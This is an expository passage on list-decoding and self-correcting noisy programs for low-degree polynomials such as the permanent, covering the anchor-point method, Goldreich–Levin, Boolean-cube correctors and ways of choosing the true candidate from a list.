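Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan (2001), in *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR lemma*, solved this problem by making all the lines pass through one point y, the anchor point. A polynomial has the same value at y on every line through y, so this value can serve as its label. Each possible label v has its own program, which treats an input x as follows.

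1. Run the noisy program on the points of the line through y and x.
2. Find all polynomials of degree at most d, in one variable, that match these values on at least a fraction a/2 of the line, where a is the agreement of the noisy program with the true function.
3. If exactly one of them has the value v at y, return its value at x. Otherwise, return anything.

The 2 by 2 case over the field of size 101 shows how the label works. Let y be the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (3, 1), whose permanent is 5 and whose determinant is −1, or 100 in this field. The line consists of the points (1 − t)y + tx, so t = 0 gives y and t = 1 gives x. The table shows the two candidates for two inputs.

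| Rows of x | Candidate on the line | Value at y | Value at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | 5 + 8t − 3t² | 5 | 10 |
| (1, 2), (3, 4) | −1 + 2t − 3t² | 100 | 99 |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | 5 − 6t + 2t² | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | −1 − 2t + 2t² | 100 | 100 |

The program for v = 5 returns 10 and 1, which are the two permanents. The program for v = 100 returns the two determinants.

The anchor point has to be random. At the identity matrix, for instance, the permanent and determinant are both 1, so both candidates would have the same label on every line through it. At a random matrix over the field of size 10,007, the permanent and determinant are equal with probability at most 0.1%.

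The procedure for building the list uses one extra line to avoid writing a program for each of the q possible values of v. It draws a second random point, list-decodes the line through that point and y, and evaluates each candidate at y. Each resulting value gives one program. The true polynomial is very likely among the candidates, so one of the values is very likely correct, but the user needs other information to find out which.

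### Why the right value gives a mostly correct program

Let f be the true polynomial, and suppose v = f(y). For random x and y, the program can fail only if f is missing from the list for the line or another candidate on the list also has the value v at y.

Consider first the chance that f is missing. The line corrector stopped at an error rate of a quarter because an adversary could concentrate errors on the lines through one particular input. Here, x and y are both random, and the points of the line are therefore pairwise independent. For any two different values of t, each pair of points comes from exactly one choice of x and y. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that f matches fewer than a fraction a/2 of the points with probability at most

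4/(aq).

If the agreement is 10% and the field has 10,007 elements, the expected number of matches is about 1,001, and the probability of fewer than 501 matches is below 0.4%.

The second kind of failure seems harder to exclude, since y is always the point at t = 0 and an adversary might arrange for false candidates to meet f there. But the candidates depend only on the points of the line and the program's values at them. They do not depend on which two of these points the user drew first. One can therefore imagine that the line is drawn first, and that y is then chosen at random from its q points. A false candidate agrees with f on at most d of them, so it has the same value at y with probability at most d/q. For a list of length L, the probability that any of them does is at most

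Ld/q.

In the example, the Johnson bound allows at most 32 polynomials with 501 matches on a line of 10,007 points. At most 31 of them are false, and together they cause a failure with probability at most 310/10,007, or about 3.1%.

The two bounds add up to about 3.5%, averaged over all choices of x and y. By Markov's inequality, more than 80% of anchor points give a program that is wrong on at most 20% of inputs. Because the anchor point stays the same for all inputs, the program is a fixed function, and the curve corrector can remove its errors.

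In the original proof, Sudan and colleagues make each of the two failure probabilities at most 1/64. At least half of all anchor points then give a program with an error rate of at most 1/16, so the 1991 line corrector is enough for the final step.

### Agreement, list length and queries

The theorem of Sudan and colleagues applies when the agreement exceeds c√(d/q) for some constant c. For degree 10 over the field of size 10,007, the constants in their proof would require an agreement of more than 51%, although the calculation above works at 10%. Sudan and colleagues note that the method works for any c greater than √2 if d/q is small enough, which corresponds to an agreement of about 4.5% in this example. *A Fourier analytic approach to Reed Muller decoding* also quotes their result this way, as an error rate of up to 1 − √(2d/q).

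Their proof decodes each line with Sudan's 1997 algorithm, which needs more matches than the later algorithm of Guruswami and Sudan. With the later algorithm, 4% agreement is enough in the example. If the program keeps every candidate with at least 350 matches, the two failure probabilities add up to about 30%. The error rate is therefore below 49% for more than a third of anchor points, and the curve corrector can handle that rate.

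Over the field of size 101, the same bounds give no guarantee even at 50% agreement. Each false candidate can share the value at the anchor point with probability up to 10%, and a line of 101 points leaves too little room for random variation in the number of matches.

The list has on the order of 1/a entries. In the example with 10% agreement, one anchor point gives at most 32 programs, because the line that supplies the values has at most 32 candidates. For each polynomial with this agreement, one anchor point has at most about an 18% chance of failing to give a working program. The Johnson bound on the whole input space allows at most ten such polynomials, so after five independent anchor points, the list includes all of them with probability above 99%.

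The list has up to 160 entries, including duplicates and possibly some that compute nothing useful. Testing the entries on random inputs can remove both. The test discards any entry that matches the noisy program much less than 10% of the time. It also detects duplicates, because different polynomials agree on at most 0.1% of inputs, so two entries that agree on a few random inputs almost certainly compute the same one. The test does not show which of the remaining polynomials is the permanent.

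Each program on the list runs the noisy program many times. A curve of 100 points requires 100 runs of the anchored program, each of which runs the noisy program at all 10,007 points of a line, so one attempt takes about a million runs of the noisy program. In a larger field, the anchored program can use a random sample of the line instead. From n points, Guruswami and Sudan's algorithm recovers polynomials with more than √(nd) matches. The true polynomial has about a·n matches, so the sample needs more than d/a² points, or 1,000 in the example. With 5,000 points and a cut-off at 300 matches, the true polynomial is missing from the list with probability about 1%, however large the field is. The total running time is polynomial in the degree, the number of variables, 1/a and the logarithm of the field size.

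Grossman and Moshkovitz (2018), in *Amplification and Derandomization Without Slowdown*, studied the same step from list decoding to unique decoding when the user can read the program's entire table of values. Their algorithm returns on the order of 1/a functions, such that every polynomial with agreement a differs from one of them on at most a fraction ε of inputs. It requires a to exceed ε + 2√(d/q), and ε to exceed the cube root of 2/q. For degree 10 over the field of size 10,007, a must therefore exceed about 12.2%. The algorithm fails with probability exponentially small in the size of the table, and its running time is nearly linear in that size if the field is small compared with the table. A table of all 10 by 10 matrices over this field would have about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so the algorithm is practical only for polynomials in a few variables.

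### What follows for hard functions

Sudan and colleagues developed the method to study how hard functions are to compute on average. They worked with circuits, computing devices that each take inputs of one fixed size. A circuit can have any constants built in, including a good anchor point and the right value at it. Nobody has to find this value, because the circuit containing it only has to exist.

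Suppose a small circuit computed the permanent on 10% of all 10 by 10 matrices over the field of size 10,007. Combining it with the anchored program and the curve corrector would give a somewhat larger circuit that computes the permanent on every matrix. More generally, if no circuit of polynomial size computes the permanent of every n by n matrix, then none computes it on more than a fraction of about √(2n/q) of them, provided that n/q is small and the field size is at most polynomial in n. This is much stronger than the conclusion from the interpolation corrector, which excluded only programs with an error rate of at most 1/(3(n + 1)).

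The main application was to pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string into a long one that no small circuit can distinguish from a truly random one. Impagliazzo and Wigderson had proved that such generators can replace the randomness in any efficient randomised algorithm if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. Their proof made the problem harder in three stages, the first of which encoded it as a polynomial in several variables. Sudan and colleagues showed that the first stage alone makes the problem hard enough.

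### Earlier algorithms

Goldreich and colleagues presented the first algorithm for this range of agreement in 1995. It recovers the polynomials themselves, listing the coefficients of every polynomial of degree d that has agreement a with the program, as long as a is at least a constant times √(d/q). For m variables, the running time is (m/a) raised to a power proportional to d, which is polynomial in the number of variables for any fixed degree but exponential in the degree.

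For degree 1, their algorithm finds the coefficients one at a time. Once it has a list of candidates for the first i coefficients, it tests each one in three steps.

1. Fix the remaining m − i variables at random values.
2. Run the program for many random choices of the first i variables, and subtract the candidate's contribution from each output.
3. Keep the candidate if one result occurs noticeably more often than a fraction 1/q of the time. Repeat with other fixed values before rejecting it.

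If the first i coefficients are right, then whenever the program's output is right, the subtraction leaves only the contribution of the fixed variables, which is constant. Wrong coefficients can also pass the test, but only if they belong to another linear function that fits the restricted program well, and few such functions exist.

To extend a candidate by one coefficient, the algorithm runs the program on two inputs that differ only in the next variable. The two outputs give two linear equations for the new coefficient and the unknown constant, and the solution is correct if both outputs are. Because the algorithm doesn't have to try all q values for the coefficient, its running time stays polynomial in m and 1/ε for any agreement of 1/q + ε.

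For linear functions over the field of size 101, this algorithm works at any agreement above 1%, while the anchor method needs at least 14% even with a constant of √2. Goldreich and colleagues note that the anchor method replaces their algorithm except at degree 1. Over the field of two elements, their algorithm is essentially one that Goldreich and Leonid Levin found in 1989 while studying which bits a one-way function hides.

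An algorithm that writes out the coefficients cannot be fast when both the degree and the number of variables are large. It can instead return programs that compute the polynomials, as the anchor method does. Sanjeev Arora and Madhu Sudan gave the first such algorithm in 1997. According to Goldreich and colleagues, it runs in time polynomial in both the degree and the number of variables, but it needs an agreement of at least d^A/q^B, where A and B are unspecified constants. Its analysis relied on a difficult theorem about low-degree tests, which check whether a program agrees with some low-degree polynomial on a noticeable fraction of inputs. Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan's proof uses only Chebyshev's and Markov's inequalities and the bound on the number of candidates, and it also lowers the required agreement.

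For degree 2 or more, none of these algorithms works down to an agreement of d/q. At that level, the number of polynomials close to some programs grows exponentially with the number of variables, so no short list can contain them all. Goldreich and colleagues also give evidence that the problem becomes computationally hard very close to d/q, even with two variables.

### How many queries are necessary

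A corrector cannot run the program arbitrarily few times. Suppose the true function f is a random polynomial of degree at most d, and on each input the program independently returns the right value with probability a and a random value otherwise. A corrector that runs the program Q times then gets about aQ right values.

If a corrector has the right values of f at no more than d inputs, none of them x, these values contain no information about f(x). For each of these inputs, there is a polynomial of degree 1 that is zero there and equal to 1 at x. The product of these polynomials has degree at most d, is zero at all of these inputs and equals 1 at x. Adding a suitable multiple of the product to f changes f(x) to any chosen value without changing the known values, so every value at x is equally likely.

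The corrector thus needs at least d + 1 right values, which takes about (d + 1)/a runs, including those it makes while building the list. For degree 10 and an agreement of 10%, this is about 110 runs. Running the program on x itself hardly helps, because that result is right only 10% of the time. Choosing one entry from a short list does not change the bound much either, because a choice among fewer than q programs carries less information than one field element and so can replace about one right value. The value at the anchor point serves as that replacement.

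The anchored program needs more than d/a² runs for each line, while this lower bound is about d/a. The difference comes from the line decoder, which needs more than √(nd) matches among n points, although d + 1 correct values would determine the polynomial if we knew which ones were correct. The final correction multiplies the number of runs by the number of points on the curve.

The corrector must also be able to choose its queries. For linear functions over the field of two elements, Goldreich and colleagues point out that a corrector that worked from only random inputs and the program's outputs on them would solve a well-known open problem, decoding random linear codes. It would also solve learning parity with noise, which researchers generally believe is hard even when the errors are random. An algorithm that chooses its queries can compare outputs on inputs that differ in a single variable,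 as in the method for degree 1.

### Anchor points with a known value

In some settings, the true value at the anchor point is available from the start. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues, 2022) uses this to improve data structures for evaluating polynomials. Such a data structure prepares a table from a polynomial's coefficients. When it later receives points, it must quickly return the polynomial's values there using only the table.

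Suppose a data structure gives the right value for only a small fraction a of all polynomial-point pairs. Over a prime field, if a is greater than 2√(d/q), Asadi and colleagues turn it into one that works for every polynomial and every point, with a failure probability on the order of √(d/q). During preparation, their method computes the polynomial's value at a random anchor point directly from the coefficients and stores it. For each query, it list-decodes the line through the query and the anchor point and keeps a candidate that has the stored value at the anchor point. Because the method doesn't have to guess this value, it needs only one program instead of a list.

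This is enough if the original data structure gives the right value for the polynomial in question on at least a fraction a of the points. But it may fail completely on some polynomials, for example on all those whose first coefficient is not zero. The method therefore writes the polynomial p as

p = p₁ + p₂ − p₃ − p₄ + u.

The data structure works on a noticeable fraction of points for each of the four polynomials p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and u has so few non-zero coefficients that one can evaluate it directly. The proof that such a decomposition exists and that random sampling finds it comes from additive combinatorics, the study of sums of elements of large sets.

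The new data structure needs about four times as much memory as the original. Answering a query takes q² times as long, up to a constant factor and smaller terms, because the line corrector in the last step reads q points and the anchor method reads another line for each point.

Asadi and colleagues also prove results for matrix multiplication, for multiplying a stored matrix by vectors that arrive later, and for all data structure problems in which each answer is a linear function of the input. In these proofs, they use the additive decomposition without an anchor point. For matrix multiplication, they turn an algorithm that is correct on a fraction a of all pairs of matrices into one that is correct on every pair with high probability. If a is a constant such as 1%, the running time grows only by a constant factor.

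The standard corrector for matrix multiplication splits each of the matrices A and B into two random parts and adds up the four products. It needs an algorithm that is right more than three quarters of the time. Below that, random splitting can fail altogether. For example, over the field of two elements, suppose an algorithm is right when the top left entry of A is 0 and returns a zero matrix otherwise. It is right at least half of the time. But if the entry is 1, any way of writing A as a sum must include a matrix whose top left entry is also 1, and the algorithm returns a zero matrix for every product with that matrix on the left.

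In this case, the new method first adds a random low-rank matrix to B, and to A if necessary. This moves the matrices into a large subspace where every element has many decompositions into four matrices that the algorithm multiplies correctly. Computing the product with the low-rank matrix separately takes little computation. Not every random choice works, so the method checks each result with a test by Rūsiņš Freivalds, which verifies a matrix product in about n² steps, and tries again if the result is wrong.

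Some linear problems allow no useful correction when the solver may be wrong on most of the answers that matter. Asadi and colleagues take a linear function with m outputs that is as hard to compute as possible, and append so many zeros that the original outputs make up only 1% of the total. A circuit that always returns zeros is right on at least 99% of the outputs, so any method for correcting it would have to compute the hard function from scratch. Low-degree polynomials over a large field cannot be padded with zeros in this way, because a polynomial of degree d over a field of q elements, unless it is zero everywhere, is non-zero on at least a fraction 1 − d/q of all points.

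## Yes-or-no answers and small fields

The high error rates in the earlier sections depend on large fields, over which two low-degree polynomials differ on almost every input. Over a small field, they can agree on most inputs. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenvalue Bounds for Symmetric Markov Chains on Multislices With Applications*, quote the exact distance for a field of any size q. If dividing d by q − 1 gives quotient α and remainder β, the distance is

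(1 − β/q) · q^(−α).

For d below q − 1, the relative distance is the familiar 1 − d/q. For degree 10, the unique-decoding barrier is 45% over the field of size 101, 4.5% over size 11, 1.2% over size 5 and 0.05% over size 2.

### Inputs of zeros and ones

The simplest yes-or-no functions are linear functions of n bits, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ modulo 2, where each coefficient is 0 or 1. If two of them have different coefficients for xᵢ, flipping xᵢ changes the value of one but not the other. So in each pair of inputs that differ only in xᵢ, the two functions agree on one input and disagree on the other. They therefore differ on exactly half of all inputs, and unique correction stops at an error rate of one quarter.

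For degree d, the distance is 2^(−d). The proof is by induction on the number of variables. Any non-zero polynomial can be written as x₁ · g + h, where g and h do not contain x₁. If g is zero, the polynomial is h, which has fewer variables, so the induction hypothesis applies. Otherwise g has degree at most d − 1, so it is non-zero for at least a fraction 2^(−(d−1)) of the settings of the other variables. For each of these settings, the polynomial's values at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 differ by g, so at least one of them is non-zero. The polynomial is therefore non-zero on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of all inputs. The product of d variables attains this bound.

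| Degree | Distance, inputs 0 and 1 | Barrier, inputs 0 and 1 | Barrier, field of size 10,007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 49.995% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% | 49.990% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.25% | 49.985% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 3.125% | 49.980% |
| 5 | 3.125% | 1.5625% | 49.975% |

The induction uses only the fact that the inputs are zeros and ones, so the values may come from a large field or be whole numbers. Suppose a program for the 10 by 10 permanent accepts only matrices of zeros and ones. Adding the product of the main diagonal entries to the permanent gives another polynomial of degree 10. The two polynomials differ only when all ten diagonal entries are 1, which happens for one matrix in 1,024. The barrier is half that fraction, about 0.05%, compared with 45% for a program that accepts every matrix over the field of size 101.

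### Two queries for a linear function

The two-query corrector from the first section, which returns f(x + r) − f(r) for a random r, also works for linear functions of bits, where subtraction is the same as addition modulo 2. The result is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ. At an error rate of δ = 1/4 − ε, this bound is 1/2 + 2ε, and Trevisan notes that a majority vote over about (log n)/ε² attempts is then reliable enough to recover all n coefficients, one at a time.

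Modulo 2, two wrong values cancel, so the corrector fails only if exactly one is wrong. If errors occur independently at random across the inputs at rate δ, the corrector succeeds with probability about (1 − δ)² + δ², which is above one half whenever δ is below one half. At an error rate of 40%, for example, it is 52%.

An adversary can prevent this at a rate of one quarter. Consider a program that returns the product x₁x₂. It agrees with three linear functions, namely 0, x₁ and x₂, on three quarters of all inputs each. At the input with x₁ = 1 and all other bits 0, the corrector returns

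(r₁ + 1)r₂ + r₁r₂ = r₂,

which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a vote cannot settle the value. The line corrector also stopped at about a quarter over large fields, but there a better choice of queries helped. Here a quarter is the barrier itself, and the simplest corrector already reaches it.

### The Goldreich–Levin algorithm

A program that answers by coin toss is right on about half of its inputs, so agreement is informative only above one half. Goldreich and Levin's 1989 algorithm finds every linear function that agrees with the program on at least a 1/2 + ε fraction of inputs, for any ε > 0.

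The two-query corrector fails at such low agreement because it needs two values from the program, and either may be wrong. If the user already knew f(r), one run on z + r would give f(z) with probability at least 1/2 + ε. A majority vote over about 1/ε² different points r would then be right most of the time. But guessing f independently at all these points would take 2^(1/ε²) guesses or more. The algorithm instead guesses f at a few points and uses linearity to calculate the rest.

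1. Draw l inputs r₁, …, r_l at random, where 2ˡ is a suitable multiple of 1/ε².
2. For each of the 2ˡ ways to choose bits b₁, …, b_l, suppose that f(r₁) = b₁, …, f(r_l) = b_l, and build a new program from this guess.
3. On input z, the new program goes through every non-empty set S of indices. It adds up the points rⱼ with j in S to get r_S, and the corresponding bits to get b_S. It then runs the noisy program on z + r_S, adds b_S to the result, and returns the most frequent outcome over all S.
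4. Apply the two-query corrector to each new program, and put the resulting linear function on the list.

One of the guesses is right, and for that guess linearity gives b_S = f(r_S) for every set S. Each of the 2ˡ − 1 votes is then right whenever the noisy program is right on the corresponding z + r_S. The guessed values have the same role as the value at the anchor point in the previous section.

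The votes are not independent, since all the points r_S come from the same l points. But they are pairwise independent. For two different sets S and T, some index j belongs to only one of them, say T. Fix all the drawn points except rⱼ. Then r_S is fixed, while r_T contains rⱼ and is still uniformly random. So r_S gives no information about r_T, and Chebyshev's inequality applies as it did for random curves. With N votes, the majority is wrong with probability at most

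1/(4Nε²).

For an agreement of 60%, ε is 0.1. Ten random points give 1,023 votes, and the majority is wrong with probability below 2.5% on any given input. By Markov's inequality, the program built from the right guess has an error rate above 1/8 with probability below 20%. If its error rate is at most 1/8, the two-query corrector with a vote recovers the linear function. Repeating the process with fresh random points further reduces the chance of missing the function.

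The list has 1,024 entries, but most are spurious. As Trevisan explains, replacing the values 0 and 1 with 1 and −1 turns every program into a vector of length 1 and the linear functions into perpendicular axes. An agreement of 1/2 + ε with a linear function corresponds to a coordinate of 2ε along its axis. The squares of all coordinates add up to 1, so at most 1/(4ε²) linear functions have agreement 1/2 + ε or more. For an agreement of 60%, that is at most 25 functions. Testing the entries on random inputs can remove most of those with lower agreement.

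The bound has the right order of magnitude. A program that returns the majority of 15 input bits agrees with each bit on 60.5% of inputs, so all 15 belong on the list. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) uses majorities to show that lists of order 1/ε² are unavoidable.

Trevisan's version runs in time on the order of (n log n)/ε⁴. *Query complexity lower bounds for local list-decoding and hard-core predicates* (2024) describes the method as a local list decoder that makes on the order of n/ε² queries. No algorithm can work when the agreement is exactly one half, because a program that always returns 0 agrees with all 2ⁿ linear functions on at least half of the inputs.

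For degree d over the field with two elements, the corresponding limit is an error rate of 2^(−d), the full distance. According to *The List-Decoding Size of Reed-Muller Codes* (2008), Gopalan, Klivans and Zuckerman proved that year that lists stay bounded below this limit. They also gave a local algorithm. At the limit, the list grows with the number of variables. For example, with 100 variables and degree 2, the zero program differs from each of the 4,950 products of two different variables on exactly a quarter of the inputs.

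### When the values are not bits

The Boolean cube is the set of all inputs of n zeros and ones. A polynomial on it can take values in the real numbers or in any Abelian group, which is a set with a commutative addition that allows subtraction. The distance is still 2^(−d), but the correctors above no longer work. With ordinary addition, x + r is usually not in the cube. Addition modulo 2 would keep it there, but then f(x + r) − f(r) would no longer equal f(x). Correcting along lines also fails, because a line through two points of the cube contains no third point of the cube. Any coordinate in which the two points differ takes the values 0 and 1 only once each along the line.

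*Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids* (Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan, 2018) replaces lines with smaller cubes. Its corrector randomly divides the n variables into an even number of buckets. Starting from x and flipping all the variables in any subset of the buckets gives a point of a smaller cube that contains x. On this cube, f is a polynomial of degree at most d with one variable per bucket.

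If the corrector flips exactly half of the buckets, every bit of x changes with probability one half, independently of the others, so the query is uniformly random. With other choices, the query tends to be too close to x or too far from it. The corrector therefore uses only these balanced points. This can work only if the values at those points determine the value at x.

Four buckets are enough for linear functions modulo 2, even with a constant term. Flipping buckets 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3 gives three values whose sum is f(x), because buckets 1, 2 and 3 are each flipped twice, so their effects cancel, and bucket 4 is never flipped. With real values, the effects do not cancel, and no other combination works, because the number of flipped buckets minus 2 is a linear function that is zero at every balanced point but −2 at x. This function does not rule out recovery modulo 2, where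 −2 equals zero.

The same happens in any field of characteristic p if half the number of buckets is a power of p greater than d. Bafna and colleagues' corrector makes at most 4ᵏ queries for some k no larger than pd, regardless of the number of variables. The error rate it tolerates shrinks exponentially with k.

For real values, they proved that the number of queries must grow with the number of variables n, even for linear functions. Suppose there are a million variables and the adversary corrupts every input in which the number of ones differs from 500,000 by more than 2,500. These make up less than a millionth of all inputs. To find the value at the input of all ones, the corrector has to write this input as a weighted sum of uncorrupted inputs, with weights adding up to 1. The all-ones input has 500,000 more ones than the average input, while each uncorrupted input differs from the average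 by at most 2,500, so the absolute values of the weights must add up to at least 200. This sum must grow with n, but a combination of only a few vectors of zeros and ones never requires very large weights, so the number of queries must be at least on the order of log n/log log n.

Detecting errors is easier than correcting them in this setting. Bafna and colleagues also gave a test for whether a program is close to some polynomial of degree d on the cube. The number of queries the test makes depends only on d and the required accuracy, whatever the field.

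### Reducing the error rate in steps

In their paper on linear functions, Amireddy and colleagues nearly matched this lower bound for all Abelian groups. Their corrector, which improves the program in three stages, tolerates any error rate that is below one quarter by a fixed margin and makes about log n queries, up to factors of log log n.

1. Draw a random smaller cube through x with a constant number of buckets, run the program on all its points, and find the closest linear function by exhaustive search. Its value at x is right for most inputs x, so this gives a program with a small constant error rate.
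2. Repeat a similar procedure on three random cubes through x and take a vote. This lowers a small error rate δ to at most δ^1.1. Applying the step to its own output about log log log n times brings the error rate below roughly 1/log n.
3. Calculate f(x) from about log n nearly balanced points, all of which are likely to be right at this error rate.

The first two stages need to work only for most inputs, which helps because the points of a small cube are not pairwise independent. Two points that differ in only a few buckets are noisy copies of each other. But most pairs differ in about half of the buckets, and for a random x their errors are close enough to independent for the variance calculation to work.

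The third stage has to work for every input. By the lower bound argument, it needs large weights, and Amireddy and colleagues construct points for which the weights grow exponentially with the number of queries. The weights are whole numbers, so the method works in every Abelian group, where multiplying by a whole number means repeated addition.

*Low Degree Local Correction Over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to every fixed degree d. The first two stages carry over. The third uses buckets of unequal sizes, some exponentially smaller than others, which provides enough nearly balanced points to determine a polynomial of degree d. The corrector makes about (log n)ᵈ queries and tolerates error rates up to any fixed margin below the barrier of 2^(−(d+1)). Whether about log n queries suffice for higher degrees is open. If some fixed positive whole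 number times any group element is zero, as in a finite field of fixed characteristic, the number of queries does not depend on n.

### Lists on the Boolean cube

For list correction, Amireddy and colleagues first had to show that lists are short. For linear functions with values in an arbitrary group, the Johnson bound guarantees this only up to an error rate of 1 − 1/√2, or about 29%. The argument with perpendicular axes reaches one half, but only for values modulo 2. Amireddy and colleagues proved that for every Abelian group and any fixed ε > 0, the list length at an error rate of 1/2 − ε is at most polynomial in 1/ε. For degree d, the limit on the error rate is 2^(−d), and the bound on the list length is exponential in a power of 1/ε but does not depend on the number of variables or on the group.

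The algorithm resembles the anchor method from the previous section, but its anchor is a smaller cube instead of a single point, and it labels each candidate with its values on that whole smaller cube. A single point is not enough to tell the candidates apart here. Over a large field, two candidates rarely have the same value at a random point, but on the full cube, two different linear functions can agree on half of all points, and two different polynomials of degree 5 can agree on 97% of them.

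Exhaustive search finds the possible labels, and each label gives one program. On input z, the program forms a cube that contains both z and the anchor cube and has twice as many buckets as the anchor cube. It then lists the polynomials that fit the noisy program on this larger cube and returns the value at z of the one with the right label. This program is right on most inputs, and the unique corrector removes the remaining errors. The number of queries needed to build the list of programs does not depend on n, and each program on the list makes about (log n)ᵈ queries.

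Amireddy and colleagues (2025) let each variable take s values instead of two. For sums of functions that each depend on at most d variables, their method corrects error rates up to s^(−d) minus any fixed positive margin. When s = 3 and d = 2, s^(−d) is 1/9.

### Larger grids for real values

The lower bound of Bafna and colleagues applies to inputs of zeros and ones. Dvir's *Constant query LCCs over the reals* (2026) shows that a constant number of queries is enough for real-valued polynomials if each variable ranges over a long interval of whole numbers. This disproves a conjecture he made in 2016. He credits the complete construction to the AI model ChatGPT Astra.

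Two queries are not enough for real-valued codes of growing size, and a theorem in geometry rules out queries along lines. The new corrector instead queries points along random quadratic curves that pass through several grid points. In each coordinate, a curve through the value t has the form t + Az + Bz², and the corrector reads it at z = 1/m for several pairwise coprime whole numbers m. Given A, the Chinese remainder theorem gives a B that makes the curve's values at all these points whole numbers.

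For example, with m = 2, 3 and 5 and A = 1, one can take B = 870. The curve then passes through t + 218, t + 97 and t + 35, and every linear function f satisfies

f(t) = (4/3) · f(t + 218) − (9/2) · f(t + 97) + (25/6) · f(t + 35).

The weights depend only on the values of m, so they are the same in every coordinate, even though each coordinate has its own random A and B. Dvir chooses values of m that lie close together, which spreads each query almost evenly over the grid.

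With q queries, where q is odd, the method handles polynomials of degree (q − 1)/2 and tolerates an error rate of 1/(8q). This is about 4% for linear functions, which need three queries, and 2.5% for quadratic ones, which need five. For linear functions of n variables, each variable has to range over on the order of n⁵ values. On such a large grid the barrier is close to one half, far above the error rates the method tolerates.

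## Choosing the right candidate from the list

When a list contains both the permanent and the permanent plus 1, the program's outputs may fit both equally well. By the argument with P and Q, the user then cannot tell which is right by running the program more often, and needs information about the function from another source.

Choosing among candidates is necessary when the wrong values are coherent. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if the wrong values are random, the list very likely contains only the true polynomial.

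### One trusted value

The simplest kind of outside information is the true value f(y) at one input y. Two different candidates have the same value at a random y with probability at most d/q. A list of L candidates contains L(L − 1)/2 pairs, so by the union bound, the probability that any two coincide at y is at most

L(L − 1)d/(2q).

At 30% agreement, the simple bound of 2/a allows at most six candidates. With degree 10 and a field of size 10,007, the formula limits the probability of failing to separate them to 300/20,014, or about 1.5%, so one trusted value at a random matrix separates all six with probability at least 98.5%. The Johnson bound allows only three candidates at this agreement, which raises that lower bound to 99.7%.

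The user can evaluate the candidates at y before asking for the trusted value there. If two of them agree, the user draws another y. Once all the candidates differ at y, one trusted value is enough to identify the right one.

Over the field of size 101, the guarantee is much weaker. At 30% agreement, neither bound limits the list's length, since the Johnson bound applies only above √(d/q), which is 31%. Even for six candidates, the formula gives 300/202, which guarantees nothing because it is more than 1. At 50% agreement, the Johnson bound allows at most two candidates, and a random trusted value separates them with probability at least 90%.

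More trusted values make up for a small field. A given pair of candidates agrees at k independent random points with probability at most (d/q)ᵏ. Three trusted values over the field of size 101 separate six candidates with probability at least 98.5%, the same as one value over the field of size 10,007. For linear functions of bits, two candidates agree on half of all inputs, so a random trusted value rules out a given false candidate only half the time. At 60% agreement, the list can have 25 entries, and twelve random trusted bits rule out all 24 false ones with probability 99.4%.

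### Where the trusted value comes from

The user may be able to compute one value with a great deal of computation. A formula by Herbert Ryser gives the permanent of an n by n matrix in about n · 2ⁿ operations. For a 50 by 50 matrix, that is about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 650 days on a single processor core that performs a billion per second. A large computing cluster could do this once but not for every matrix of interest. In the data structures of Asadi and colleagues, the value is easy to compute because the preprocessing step has the polynomial's coefficients.

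Testing candidates on matrices whose permanents are easy to compute may not rule out every wrong one. If a 10 by 10 matrix consists of five 2 by 2 blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its permanent is the product of the five blocks' permanents. A random matrix of this form will almost always rule out the determinant, because the two values differ. But no number of these matrices can rule out the permanent plus x₁₃, where x₁₃ is the third entry of the first row, because x₁₃ is always zero. The bound of d/q does not apply here, since it holds only for points drawn from the whole input space.

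The point y must also be unpredictable. An adversary who knows y before writing the program can use the false polynomial f + x₁₁ − y₁₁, which has the right value at y. A user who first evaluates the candidates at y will notice that two of them agree there and choose another point, but a user who relies on a fixed, published reference value will not.

If a wrong trusted value matches no candidate, the user learns that something is wrong. If it matches a false candidate, the user selects that candidate for every future input. A random mistake rarely matches a false candidate, since only two of the 10,006 wrong values belong to the false candidates on a list of three. But a source that shares the program's errors can match one every time. For example, a second program written from the same mistaken specification might also add 1 to the permanent.

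If there are several reference values and a share η of them is wrong, the true candidate matches the remaining 1 − η, while a false candidate can match at most η plus about d/q. Choosing the candidate with the most matches therefore works as long as η stays below a limit slightly under one half. The reference values are in effect a second noisy source for the same function, and the unique-decoding barrier applies to them too.

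### Advice in circuits

In circuit complexity, each input size may have its own unrelated circuit, which Impagliazzo, in *Hardness as Randomness*, compares to choosing a new algorithm for each input size. A circuit can therefore contain the position of the true candidate on the list, so no one has to identify it. The position takes two bits for three candidates and eight bits for the 160 entries of the earlier example. An anchor point and the value there take more space, about 1,400 bits for 10 by 10 matrices over the field of size 10,007. Complexity theorists call such built-in information advice.

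Advice is enough for the earlier proof that the permanent is hard on average, because that proof only requires that a circuit containing the correct list position exists.

Such proofs commonly use stored values. Impagliazzo's survey describes the Nisan–Wigderson construction, which applies a hard function to many overlapping selections from one short random string. If some method predicts one of the resulting bits from the others, a circuit can use that method to compute the hard function, but it needs the other bits as input. Once part of the random string is fixed, each of those other bits can depend on at most Δ of the string's remaining bits, where Δ is the largest overlap, so the circuit stores a table of at most 2^Δ values for each.

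A uniform algorithm is one finite program that has to work for every input size. The right candidate's position on the list may change irregularly with the input size, and no finite program can store infinitely many positions, even if the list never has more than two entries. The algorithm could try all candidates, but then it needs a test to recognise the right one, and such a test exists for the permanent.

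### Checking candidates by row expansion

Let M be a square matrix and M₁, M₂, … the smaller matrices left after deleting the first row and one column. These are its minors along the first row. The permanent satisfies

per(M) = M₁,₁ · per(M₁) + M₁,₂ · per(M₂) + …,

where M₁,ⱼ is the j-th entry of the first row. Nisan's check of a whole program relies on this expansion, which can also test each candidate on the list.

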